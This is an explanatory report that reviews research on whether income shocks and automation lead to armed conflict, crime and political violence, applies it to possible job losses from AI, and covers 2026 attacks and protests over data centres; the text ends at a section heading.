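Ethnic differences had a robust relationship only with smaller armed conflicts. The list favours opportunity over grievance, although slow growth could reflect either.

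Even a robust correlation can mislead about causes, whether the proposed cause is grievance or opportunity. Stevens pointed to evidence that countries with strong militaries did not have fewer civil wars, and might even have more. Fearon replied that cities with more crime may hire more police, which does not mean that police cause crime. In the same way, governments that expect a rebellion build larger armies. Denmark does not need a huge army to prevent an insurgency, partly because its police are efficient and it could expand them if necessary. In Fearon's theory, the risk of civil war depends on how well a state could turn money into effective policing, which military spending measures poorly.

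A factor can be reliably related to war and still be of little use for forecasting it. For example, if a factor is present in 2,000 of 6,000 country-years, and wars begin in 3% of those years and 1.5% of the others, there are 60 wars in each group. Chance would very rarely produce a difference in rates this large (p is about 0.0001). But anyone who predicted a war whenever the factor was present would raise 1,940 false alarms and still miss half the wars. The area under the ROC curve would be 0.59, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

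For two of the most influential models of civil war, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, compared each variable's statistical significance with how much it helped to predict wars. They found that significance could be a very misleading guide to predictive power. They argued that researchers who did not test their forecasts on new cases would struggle to say much more than that income and population are the main factors.

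This gives both sides reason to be somewhat less confident. A significant coefficient on group inequality, mountains or political instability does not mean that the variable explains most wars. But a weak predictor may still have an effect. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) says that variables which researchers have identified as causes are typically poor predictors. Its example is commodity prices, which are central to recent research on what causes conflict. The prices of 60 commodities, combined with how much of each a country exported, did not forecast well where violence would break out.

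### What forecasting systems rely on

One of the longest public tests of civil war forecasting began around 2010, when researchers at PRIO estimated every country's risk of conflict up to 2050. They used factors such as poverty, education, population and past conflict. Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, checked the forecasts against events up to 2018:

| A forecast counts as "war" if the risk is at least | Share of wars predicted | False alarms |
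|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 30% | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |

This is a good record, but the model was better at predicting which countries would have wars than when those wars would start. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria that followed the Arab Spring because it had no direct measure of political upheaval. Its successes also appear to include wars that were already under way, which are much easier to predict than new ones.

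The model put the risk of war in the United States at around 10% in each year after 2010. This isn't directly comparable with the Western average of 0.17%, because the model includes conflicts that kill far fewer than 1,000 people, and its forecasts cover existing conflicts as well as new ones. Past conflict also raises the forecast, and the American figure is probably high because Uppsala counted the fight against al-Qaida as a conflict within the United States.

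PRIO and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which produces monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. It uses machine learning on data about past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. For 2026, PRIO (2025) forecast the most battle deaths in Ukraine (28,300), followed by Palestine/Israel (7,700) and Sudan (4,300). VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. That is useful for aid agencies, but all ten countries on the 2026 list already had armed conflicts, so the list is a weak test of whether VIEWS can foresee a new war.

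Such systems predict conflict mainly from past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only past patterns of conflict, with no data on income, inequality or government. Over a 36-month forecast, it beat a VIEWS model that used all of these data, and only the best combination of VIEWS models did marginally better. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) found that common background indicators showed strong patterns, but these did not necessarily help to predict conflict.

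Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, show why this is not more evidence that grievance is unimportant. They forecast violence between communities in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. Adding data on the environment or on governance improved a model that had no data on past conflict. Once the model included past conflict, the additional data made no real difference. They argue that past violence already reflects whatever caused it. If bad government led to fighting in a district last year, a model that includes the fighting gains little from data on the government.

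Past violence cannot play this role in a country that has had none, as would probably be the case in a rich democracy where AI led to civil war. Mueller and Rauh call such cases the "hard problem". In their data on about 190 countries, almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence. The risk was close to 40% a month immediately after violence ended, but only about 0.2% a month once a country had been at peace for ten years. Even this overstates the risk of civil war, because they count any month with at least one death, including deaths from terrorism.

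They tried to solve the problem by analysing more than four million newspaper articles. Changes in coverage, including fewer articles on ordinary subjects such as trade and business, helped the model to identify some outbreaks in countries that had long been peaceful. This suggests that the usual annual statistics sometimes miss warning signs. But these outbreaks are still hard to forecast. In May 2026, Scognamillo told The Economist that his team at UNDP found only three public models useful, including VIEWS, and only once fighting had begun. He considered all of them unreliable for predicting new conflicts.

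## What sudden losses of income and work do to armed conflict

A drought or a crash in the world price of coffee takes income from people whether or not they are likely to rebel. Economists call such an event an exogenous shock because it comes from outside the system they are studying. If armed conflict becomes more common after such shocks, lost income is probably one of the causes. Comparisons between rich and poor countries cannot establish this, because war can also cause poverty and other factors can cause both. Studies of shocks, known as natural experiments, are therefore the closest thing to a test of what mass job loss would do.

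The warning about AI concerns the onset of conflict, but many of these studies measure its incidence or intensity. Incidence is whether a conflict is under way in a given year, so it rises both when new conflicts start and when old ones continue. Intensity is the number of attacks or deaths.

### Why a slump could push either way

Lower wages make it cheaper for rebels to recruit fighters, an effect known as the opportunity-cost mechanism. But a shrinking economy also leaves rebels less to tax or steal. The government loses revenue too, so it may have to cut its police and army just as rebel recruits become cheaper.

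In this invented example, a farm worker joins the rebels if his expected gain from fighting is higher than his wage. His expected gain is his share of the loot if the rebels win, multiplied by their chance of winning.

| What changes | Monthly wage | Loot if rebels succeed | Chance of success | Expected gain | Does he join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $180 | 50% | $90 | No |
| A slump halves wages and loot | $50 | $90 | 50% | $45 | No |
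| The same slump also weakens the army | $50 | $90 | 60% | $54 | Yes |
| Only wages halve | $50 | $180 | 50% | $90 | Yes |
| Only loot doubles | $100 | $360 | 50% | $180 | Yes |

A general slump doesn't change a person's choice between working for wages and fighting for loot unless it also weakens the state. The most important factor is whether wages and loot move together, which depends on the industry. Coffee farms employ many people, so a fall in the coffee price mainly lowers wages. Oil wells employ few, so a rise in the oil price creates more to seize without giving most people better-paid work. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, credit the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó with the prediction that higher prices will reduce conflict where production needs a lot of labour and increase it where production needs a lot of capital.

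In theory, a short slump could be more dangerous than a lasting one of the same depth. One bad harvest lowers the wage that a rebel gives up by fighting this year, but it hardly changes the value of controlling the country for the next twenty years. A permanent decline also lowers the value of control, so rebels have less to gain from winning.

### Rain and growth in Africa

In the best-known natural experiment, *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used rainfall to study how economic growth affected conflict in 41 sub-Saharan African countries from 1981 to 1999. Farming there depends heavily on the weather, since the median country irrigates only 1% of its cropland. They estimated how much growth changed with rainfall, then tested whether the changes in growth predicted by rainfall were followed by more conflict. Neither corrupt governments nor rebels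 can affect the rain, so these predicted changes should be free of their influence. The method assumes that rain affects conflict only through income, so it would mislead if, for example, dry roads made it easier for rebels to move around.

They found that when growth fell by five percentage points, the probability of a conflict the following year rose by more than 12 points. Conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths were under way in 27% of country-years, so this was an increase of nearly half. The proportional increase was similar for wars with at least 1,000 deaths, though that estimate was less certain.

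That headline figure describes a much worse slump than poor rains usually caused. Rainfall typically changed by about 20% from one year to the next, which moved growth by only about one percentage point in the same year. Rainfall was also a fairly weak predictor of growth, with an F-statistic (the standard measure of its strength) of 4.5. Economists usually want at least 10 before they trust this method. Miguel and colleagues found no significant relationship in a simple comparison of actual growth with conflict, and they suspect the reason is that African income figures were so unreliable.

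Their data also include about 200 country-years of conflict but only 38 conflicts that began during the period, so roughly four-fifths of those years continued an earlier conflict. An effect on incidence could therefore mean that drought starts wars or that it prolongs existing ones.

The economist Ciccone (2011) objected that they measured rain by its change from one year to the next, when rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year. If a country gets 1,000 millimetres of rain, then 1,300, then 1,000 again, its rainfall has fallen by 23% in the final year, but there has been no drought. Ciccone used the amount of rain instead. In the same data, conflicts were more likely to start two years after *heavy* rain, and there was no significant link with rain in the previous year. When he extended the data to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict by either measure.

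Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011). They used the amount of rain to predict growth and still found that lower growth led to more conflict, although the result was slightly weaker (p = 0.053). They also argued that people may react to a fall in income even if it only brings them back to normal, because they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If so, rain in the previous year and rain two years before should have equal and opposite effects. Their estimates (−0.115 and +0.110) fit this explanation but give it little support, because neither differed significantly from zero.

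Miguel and Satyanath accept that the method stopped working after 1999. From 2000 to 2008, rainfall no longer predicted economic growth in these countries, possibly because other industries had grown faster than farming. This explains why Ciccone found nothing in the later data, but it also means those years cannot confirm the original result. Both sides agreed that research should move to smaller areas within countries. Miguel and Satyanath also warned that newer versions of the rainfall and conflict data matched the older versions imperfectly (correlations of 0.89 and 0.85), so a result could disappear when researchers updated their data for the same years.

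### Export prices and new wars

Changes in world commodity prices cause income shocks both within and beyond Africa. A country that depends on coffee exports becomes poorer when the world price falls, and it can do little about that price unless it is a very large exporter. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) used these price changes to study the outbreak of wars separately from the course of wars already under way. They found that price shocks had no effect on new conflicts, "even large shocks in high-risk nations". When export prices rose, ongoing wars were somewhat shorter and less deadly.

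This pattern counts against the idea that greater state revenue tempts rebels to seize power. It fits two other explanations, that richer governments can fight rebels better and that people with better incomes are less willing to keep fighting. Export revenue affects both government budgets and personal incomes, so a national study like this one cannot easily separate the two explanations. In an earlier version of the paper, Bazzi and Blattman (2011) argued that the whole literature on income and political instability had probably been distorted by errors and by publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results.

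For about a decade, Bazzi and Blattman's study was the main evidence that economic shocks worsen existing wars but do not start new ones. Ciccone, who had criticised the rainfall result, then used their data and reached a different conclusion. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) covers 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

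The disagreement is about how to calculate a country's average export price. Suppose a country earns half its export income from coffee and half from cotton. If the coffee price falls by 20%, the country's average export price falls by about 10%. Bazzi and Blattman updated each product's share of export income over time, using exports from two to four years earlier. The measure may then partly reflect the approach of war, which researchers were trying to avoid by using world prices. For example, if farmers abandon their coffee in a region where they expect fighting, coffee's share shrinks, and the country's average export price changes even if no world price has moved.

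When Ciccone kept each commodity's share of a country's exports fixed, a rise of about 20% in farm prices over three years reduced the annual risk of a new civil war by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30% of the usual risk. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, where the usual risk was 2.6% a year, a one-standard-deviation rise in prices cut the risk by about 60%. With shares that changed over time, the estimated effects were less than half as large and not statistically significant.

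His argument for fixed shares is good, but the result is not very secure. The p-values for the full set of countries and years are about 0.03, and most of the others are between 0.05 and 0.10. When he used only the price of each country's main farm export, which also keeps the weights fixed, the effect across all countries and the full period was no longer significant. The difference between a significant estimate and an insignificant one may also be due to chance. Falling farm incomes may well start civil wars in poor countries, and Bazzi and Blattman's study no longer provides firm evidence that they don't.

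### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied Colombia's civil war by comparing municipalities that grew a lot of coffee with others that grew less, before and after coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s. Because the municipalities were all in one country, changes in national politics should have affected them about equally. Violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. Dube and Vargas attribute this to lower wages, which meant that people gave up less income by joining an armed group.

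Oil had the opposite effect. When its price went up, violence increased more in the oil region. Local governments there received more revenue, and armed groups fought to take it. A study of average income in Colombia could have missed both effects, because falling income from coffee and rising income from oil would partly cancel out.

The Colombian government had been fighting guerrillas since the 1960s, so these shocks did not start the war. When farmers lost income in the late 1990s, armed groups already had commanders, weapons and ways of paying recruits.

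The effect of crop prices on conflict also depends on who owns the land. Blair and colleagues cite a study by Crost and Felter, which found that higher banana prices increased conflict where the fruit was grown on large plantations, but not where it was grown on small farms, which use more labour. Higher prices seem to do less to reduce conflict when most of the money goes to a few owners.

People who buy a commodity can react differently from people who produce it. McGuirk and Burke (2017), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, studied how rises in world food prices affected violence across the continent. In areas that grew food, fighting over territory decreased, but violence aimed at seizing crops and other goods increased. McGuirk and Burke explain that farmers had more to lose by becoming soldiers, while people who had to buy food saw their real wages fall and had more reason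 to steal. In regions that grew no crops, both kinds of violence increased. This is evidence that falling living standards can lead to violence, but stealing food is very different from starting a war against the government.

### What the natural experiments show together

Blair and colleagues tried to settle these disagreements with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They found 376 relevant papers on commodity prices and armed conflict, but only 46 used methods that could plausibly show whether price changes affected conflict. They were able to convert the results of 37 of these to a common scale, which gave them 88 estimates.

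The estimates show how many standard deviations conflict changes by when prices rise by one standard deviation. One way of averaging them gives the average effect in the studies themselves. The other allows for real differences between places, so it is a better guide to what would happen somewhere new.

| Commodity | Estimates | Average in these studies | Average allowing for differences between places |
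|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.17) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 (p = 0.001) | +0.010 (p = 0.001) |
| Minerals from small-scale mines | 16 | +0.004 (p = 0.03) | +0.004 (p = 0.07) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (p = 0.90) | +0.003 (p = 0.40) |
| All commodities | 88 | −0.001 (p = 0.62) | +0.004 (p = 0.22) |

On average, changes in commodity prices made no difference to conflict, because farm products and oil had opposite effects. This supports the Dal Bós' theory. Conflict also increased when prices rose for the output of small-scale mines, where people dig up gold or diamonds with simple tools. This suggests that how easily rebels can steal and sell a product also matters. Higher prices give miners better-paid work but also make the mines more attractive to armed groups.

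The two columns for farm products help show how widely the opportunity-cost mechanism applies. In the first, the evidence that higher farm prices reduce conflict is very strong. In the second, the estimated effect is less than half as large and could easily be due to chance. The effect probably varies a great deal from place to place, so a result from one farming region is an unreliable guide to another, and an even less reliable guide to job losses among programmers.

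These small numbers can still mean substantial changes in violence, because world prices can move a lot. Coffee prices nearly tripled between 1993 and 1998. Applying their average effect to a study of coffee in Peru and Colombia, Blair and colleagues estimate that this rise reduced attacks in coffee-growing areas by an amount equal to 55% of the rate in areas that grew no coffee. Oil prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2000, and by the same method they estimate that this increased paramilitary attacks in Colombia's oil-producing areas by about 16%.

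The meta-analysis does not settle whether shocks start wars or only worsen existing ones. Blair and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on onset, incidence and intensity, but that test combined all the commodities, so opposite effects would again cancel out. More than half of their estimates measured intensity. According to Ciccone, Bazzi and Blattman's study was the only one that tested whether farm prices affect the onset of full-scale civil wars. In *Oil Price Shocks and the Onset of Civil War* (2009), van der Windt found no relationship between one-year oil price shocks and onset in a preliminary analysis of the wars listed by Fearon and Laitin.

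Shocks might do more to worsen existing wars than to start new ones, plausibly because an existing rebel army can hire unemployed men immediately. Where there is no rebel army, somebody first has to raise money, buy weapons and avoid arrest, and recruits who will accept low pay do little to solve those problems. This fits Fearon and Laitin's view that a shortage of willing fighters is not what keeps most countries at peace.

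### Evidence on work itself

Price shocks can make people poorer without putting them out of work. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2011) tested the role of unemployment directly in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, using surveys from Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. Higher unemployment went with significantly fewer attacks on the government and its allies, the opposite of what we would expect if unemployed young men were easier to recruit. It had no significant relationship with attacks that killed civilians.

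This result could arise without unemployment making people peaceful. Checkpoints and roadblocks can stop attacks but also keep people from getting to work, so good security could have raised unemployment. Berman and colleagues also suggest that information is cheaper to buy in poor areas, which helps the government find insurgents. Either mechanism could hide a real effect of unemployment on recruitment. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple theory that more unemployed men means more violence, and it conflicts with Jung's finding that ethnic groups with higher unemployment started more conflicts.

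Evidence about recruitment fits the opportunity-cost mechanism better. Miguel and Satyanath list studies that link economic losses to rebel recruitment in Burundi, riots between Hindus and Muslims in India, and land invasions in Brazil. Only the Burundi evidence concerns recruitment for a war, but together the studies suggest that economic shocks can cause several kinds of unrest.

A randomised trial gives better evidence still, because chance decides who gets help. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) reports a trial of a programme for former fighters in Liberia, many of whom were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The programme offered farm training, counselling and capital such as tools and seeds. Fourteen months after it ended, the men who had accepted a place were farming more, earning more from it and spending fewer hours on illegal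 work. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in the war that had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

The former fighters in Liberia who had not yet received their capital, and expected a cash payment later, reduced their illegal and mercenary activities the most. Training without capital seemed to have little effect. This suggests that people are less likely to fight when they expect to lose income by doing so, and that regular payments may keep the peace better than a single grant or a retraining course. Governments that wanted to compensate workers displaced by AI would therefore have a reason to prefer steady support, although lawyers who lose their jobs are very different from former fighters in Liberia.

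The trial is strong evidence that better work makes men less willing to fight, at least when they have fought before and recruiters are looking for them. It could not test whether jobs prevent civil wars, because Liberia stayed at peace and the war these men might have joined had started in another country for other reasons.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from places that differ from rich countries in the ways that matter most for conflict. Blair and colleagues found that the countries in their studies were, on average, 40% as wealthy as the world average and two-thirds more prone to conflict. Many had armed groups that could take in new recruits. Miguel and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for industrial economies, where rain has little effect on growth.

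Miguel and colleagues found that growth shocks had much the same effect in richer and more democratic African countries as in others. This is only weak evidence that wealth and democracy would not protect a country from an AI shock, because only 15% of the country-years in their data counted as democratic and none of the countries was a rich industrial democracy. They think even the democracies in their data lacked the institutions to respond to a slump. Most rich countries have unemployment insurance and can borrow when tax revenue falls.

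If these results carried over and AI raised the risk of civil war by 60%, the largest of Ciccone's estimates, the risk would less than double. Even a doubling would leave any one Western country with only about a 3.4% risk over ten years. But mass displacement could be a much bigger shock than a typical fall in farm prices, so the increase could be more than 60%.

The losses from AI could also last longer. A drought usually ends within a year or two, but a translator whose profession has disappeared may never earn her old income again. Ciccone points out that changes in commodity prices tend to persist, so the studies of coffee and other crops are a better comparison than the studies of rain, but a coffee farmer can still hope that prices will recover. No study here measures what happens when a large group of people permanently loses its livelihood because the economy no longer needs its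 skills.

The biggest difference is that AI could cut wages while total output grows. For Colombia, this would be like a coffee slump and an oil boom at the same time, so people would have less to lose by fighting and more to gain. But the oil boom was dangerous because armed groups could get at the money. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries by Andersen and colleagues, which found that higher oil prices made conflicts worse in countries with a lot of oil on land but calmed them in countries with a lot offshore, where rebels can rarely reach it. Rebels could attack a data centre, but they would struggle to run one or sell what it produces.

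## What job loss to machines has led to in industrial countries

Threshing machines lowered workers' incomes while raising output on English farms two centuries ago, and industrial robots have done the same in parts of the United States since the 1990s. People who lose work this way may vote for a radical party, steal, attack members of a minority or riot. None of these amounts to civil war, but researchers have measured how much job loss contributes to each.

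### Radical votes

The best evidence on voting comes from Western Europe. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) estimated how exposed individual voters were to robots. It started from the occupations that a person with each voter's characteristics would probably have had before automation, because automation may already have affected the voter's current job. For example, someone may work in a shop because the local car factory has stopped hiring. It then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do each occupation and how quickly firms in the voter's country were installing robots.

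For example, suppose people like a certain voter used to have a 40% chance of working in a factory and a 60% chance of working in a shop. If factory work scores 0.8 for how easily machines could do it and shop work scores 0.2, her vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, whatever job she has now. If firms in her country install robots twice as fast as firms in another country, she is twice as exposed as an identical voter there.

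People more exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*, which summarises the results for elections from 1999 to 2015, puts the effect at 2.8 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 4.8%. That is a large relative increase, but more than nine in ten of these people would still not vote for the radical right. The effect on support for the radical left was a third as strong.

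The result held when Anelli and colleagues controlled for nativism, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Losing work may make people more nativist or worried about their status, so these controls could hide part of the effect of robots. People exposed to robots were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

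It is less clear why these voters turned right more than left. Radical-right parties offered trade protection and a return to an older way of life, which may appeal to people whose old jobs have gone. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects the decline of trade unions is part of the reason, and that his team was collecting data to test this. If he is right, the political effect of AI will depend partly on who organises the workers it displaces. Those workers may also have different political views to begin with, since robots mostly replaced factory workers and AI threatens many graduates.

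Politicians seem to respond to these voters. In *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024) compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Local conditions might affect both politics and the use of robots, so they predicted each zone's robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in seven European countries. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, Donald Trump made about 0.8 more campaign visits in October 2016 and 0.5 more in November, compared with averages of 0.8 and 0.3 visits per zone in those months. But the October result was significant only at the looser 10% level, and the effect over the whole campaign was not significant. Hillary Clinton's visits showed no such pattern.

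In areas with a lot of manufacturing, members of Congress also voted more conservatively where there were more robots, by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Across all areas, members' voting did not shift to the right on average, but it moved somewhat towards both extremes.

Petrova and colleagues quote Trump's speech at a metal-recycling plant in Pennsylvania, in which he blamed politicians for moving factories and jobs abroad. Gurr thought deprivation can lead to war only if people blame the political system, and a speech like this encourages them to blame it even if a robot took their job. But it also offers them the peaceful remedy of voting for the speaker. Voting for radicals could therefore make violence less likely by giving angry people a way to win, or more likely if their party wins and nothing improves. Neither study tests which of these happens.

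Colantone points out in an article from Bocconi University that import competition wiped out entire industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful. Governments could therefore tax those firms to fund help for the people and regions that lose out.

### More theft, but little sign of more violence

Stealing is a simpler way to replace lost wages than rebelling, because a thief does not need an organisation. *Robots and Crime* (Liang, Sabia and Dave, 2025) studied American counties from the early 1990s to 2010, the period with the strongest evidence that robots reduced employment. It used European robot adoption to predict American adoption. A 10% increase in exposure to robots led to 0.2–0.3% more property crime arrests, and one additional robot per 1,000 workers led to 4–5% more. The study found little evidence of an effect on violent crime.

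Data on police departments and reported crimes suggested that the rise in arrests was not due to greater police effort. The extra crime cost about $322 million in total. Liang and colleagues cite estimates that crime of all kinds costs the United States at least $4.7 trillion a year, so robots added less than 0.01% of one year's total.

The result for violent crime is more relevant here, because a civil war requires people willing to hurt others, but it does not prove that lost income never makes people violent. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a 10% rise in the wages of men without degrees was associated with a 10.8% fall in violent crime. They also cite an estimate that each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced local wages by 0.4–0.8%. Together, these figures imply that violent crime would rise by less than 1% for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, which may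 have been too small an increase for the study to detect. If AI reduced wages far more than robots did, the effect on violence could be larger.

It also matters whether machines replace workers or create work for them. One study of China in the mid-to-late 2010s found that robots reduced crime, apparently because they improved job opportunities for less educated workers. Another study, using similar data for the same years, found that robots increased crime. Liang and colleagues cannot explain why the two studies disagree.

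Displaced workers may be more likely to harm themselves than to harm other people. Liang and colleagues cite research that linked the adoption of robots in the United States to more deaths among people aged 45 to 54, mainly from drugs, suicide and heart disease. These deaths are a serious harm from automation, but they suggest despair more than revolt.

### Hate crime

Some people direct their anger at minorities. Using monthly police records from each German state, Falk, Kuhn and Zweimüller found in *Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime* (2011) that right-wing extremist crime increased with unemployment. Differences in unemployment accounted for most of the gap in such crime between the former East and West Germany. The unemployment in their data had many causes besides machines, so the study is evidence about job loss in general. *Climate of Hate* also reports that far-right votes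 and right-wing hate crimes in Germany are associated with similar factors.

A more recent study, *Community deprivation drives far-right violence* by Belgioioso, Dworschak and Gleditsch, looks at much smaller areas, using Home Office crime data for English neighbourhoods of 1,000 to 3,000 people. Measures of local income, education and environment notably improved the study's forecasts of where right-wing hate crime would happen, including in data not used to build the model. Such crime was still difficult to predict, and the study was not designed to show how it would change if a neighbourhood became richer or poorer.

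People who carry out far-right attacks tend not to be especially deprived themselves. Belgioioso and colleagues suggest that living among deprived people makes some residents see the system as unjust, and that a few of them go on to commit attacks. If job losses from AI have the same effect, surveys of attackers' own employment would understate it. For example, a man with a secure job might become violent because he has watched his town or his profession decline.

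Hate crimes are usually attacks on people with little power, whereas rebels have to fight the state. An increase in such crimes would show that job loss can lead to political violence, but it would not necessarily make civil war more likely.

### The Swing riots

The clearest case of machines causing mass unrest is the "Captain Swing" riots in England in 1830–32. They were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of farm labourers' winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

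In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used old newspapers and farm surveys to find where farmers had threshing machines, and compared this with where the riots took place across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the machines' effect on unrest look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had about half as many machines, for reasons unrelated to how angry their labourers were. Before the machines spread, parishes with different soils had similar levels of unrest. By this method, each additional machine led to 6.4–6.6 more riots.

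The estimate of 6.4 extra riots per recorded machine has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 10, and a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4. The main problem is that the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, 6.4 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine. The study is therefore strong evidence that the machines caused riots, but not that each machine caused about six.

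The effect also depended on whether labourers had alternatives. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where people could more easily find other work, the relationship between machines and riots was only a third as strong. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so they are more tentative. If they are right, the greatest danger would come from AI taking many kinds of work at once, because people who lost their jobs would then have no other work to move into.

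A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire and said the important question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

Army units eventually put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. A period of political reform followed. England did not have a civil war, even though the state was much poorer than in any rich country today and most of the people who lost work could not vote.

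The Swing riots are only one episode, and Caprettini and Voth chose them because they were famous for their violence. They note that unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare, though they don't think this is guaranteed to last. Threshing machines affected the largest group of workers in most English counties, whereas later technologies usually affected smaller groups more gradually. All the rioters were farm workers or local craftsmen, so the riots don't test Heath's view that such people become far more dangerous when displaced professionals lead them.

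### Attacks over AI in 2026

Opposition to AI and its infrastructure became violent in several places in 2026. In the early hours of 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city-county councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were at home. Neither was hurt. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Gibson had supported a proposed data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reported that opposition to data centres was widespread in the county but had never been violent before.

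Four days later, according to prosecutors, a Texan aged 20 threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI. The suspect then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) says that police found him with kerosene and a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and urged others to join him. He also faced a charge of attempted murder, according to *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (OPB, 2026).

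In September, about ten people smashed the windows of a Montreal building that belongs to Mila, an AI research institute, and covered its walls in graffiti, including the words "burn the data centers". Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that vandals also damaged the nearby premises of an AI company. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

Other people have attacked surveillance equipment. In July, police in Tennessee arrested an independent candidate for Congress who, they say, admitted shooting four licence plate readers. The Washington Examiner's *They're firebombing CEOs and shooting at local officials* also cites a *Guardian* investigation that found at least 33 apparent protest actions in 23 states against cameras made by Flock Safety. People had cut wires, toppled poles and covered lenses, and some had shared instructions for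 disabling the cameras.

#### What were the motives?

None of these accounts gives job loss as the motive. The San Francisco suspect had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents quoted in Fortune (2026), which is a fear that AI will kill people rather than take their jobs. The Indianapolis note shows that the attacker opposed data centres but not why. The Montreal graffiti was hostile to AI in general, and nobody had established the motive of the man in Tennessee. The other attacks on Flock cameras appear to be about surveillance.

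People can have several motives at once, and fear of losing work may be behind some of the general hostility to AI. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that people may become desperate when they hear that AI is both inevitable and disruptive, which could apply to any of these grievances. That fits the argument that AI leaves people without a legitimate way to get redress. But it is one interpretation of a few cases, and nothing in the court papers supports treating the attacks as a first sign of revolt by displaced workers.

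This is what we would expect if AI had not yet displaced many people, as McCrory's figures suggest. The attacks therefore don't show how people will react to mass job loss, only that AI can provoke violence for other reasons. Later job losses could add to those reasons.

### Peaceful opposition

Most of the opposition to AI was peaceful. On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists the opponents' main complaints as utility bills, water use and air pollution, so these votes are not evidence of anger about jobs.

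They do show that people who oppose AI infrastructure can win without violence. This weakens the case for an armed campaign, at least over data centres, because a resident who can stop a project by voting has little reason to shoot at a councillor. Job losses are harder to solve this way, because a town cannot stop a distant company from using AI to do the work of its accountants.

Local politics has still become more tense. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Arrests can be a poor guide to violence, since Wilkins reports that police have arrested scores of people for protesting or for defying local leaders at meetings. These people were trying to influence their local governments, not to overthrow them.

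After the shooting in Indianapolis, Protect Martindale Brightwood, a group that opposed the same data centre, condemned the attack and said it would not let violence "define this movement" (Mirror Indy, 2026). Attackers are less likely to find neighbours who will hide them or keep quiet when their own side publicly disowns them.

### What surveys can tell us

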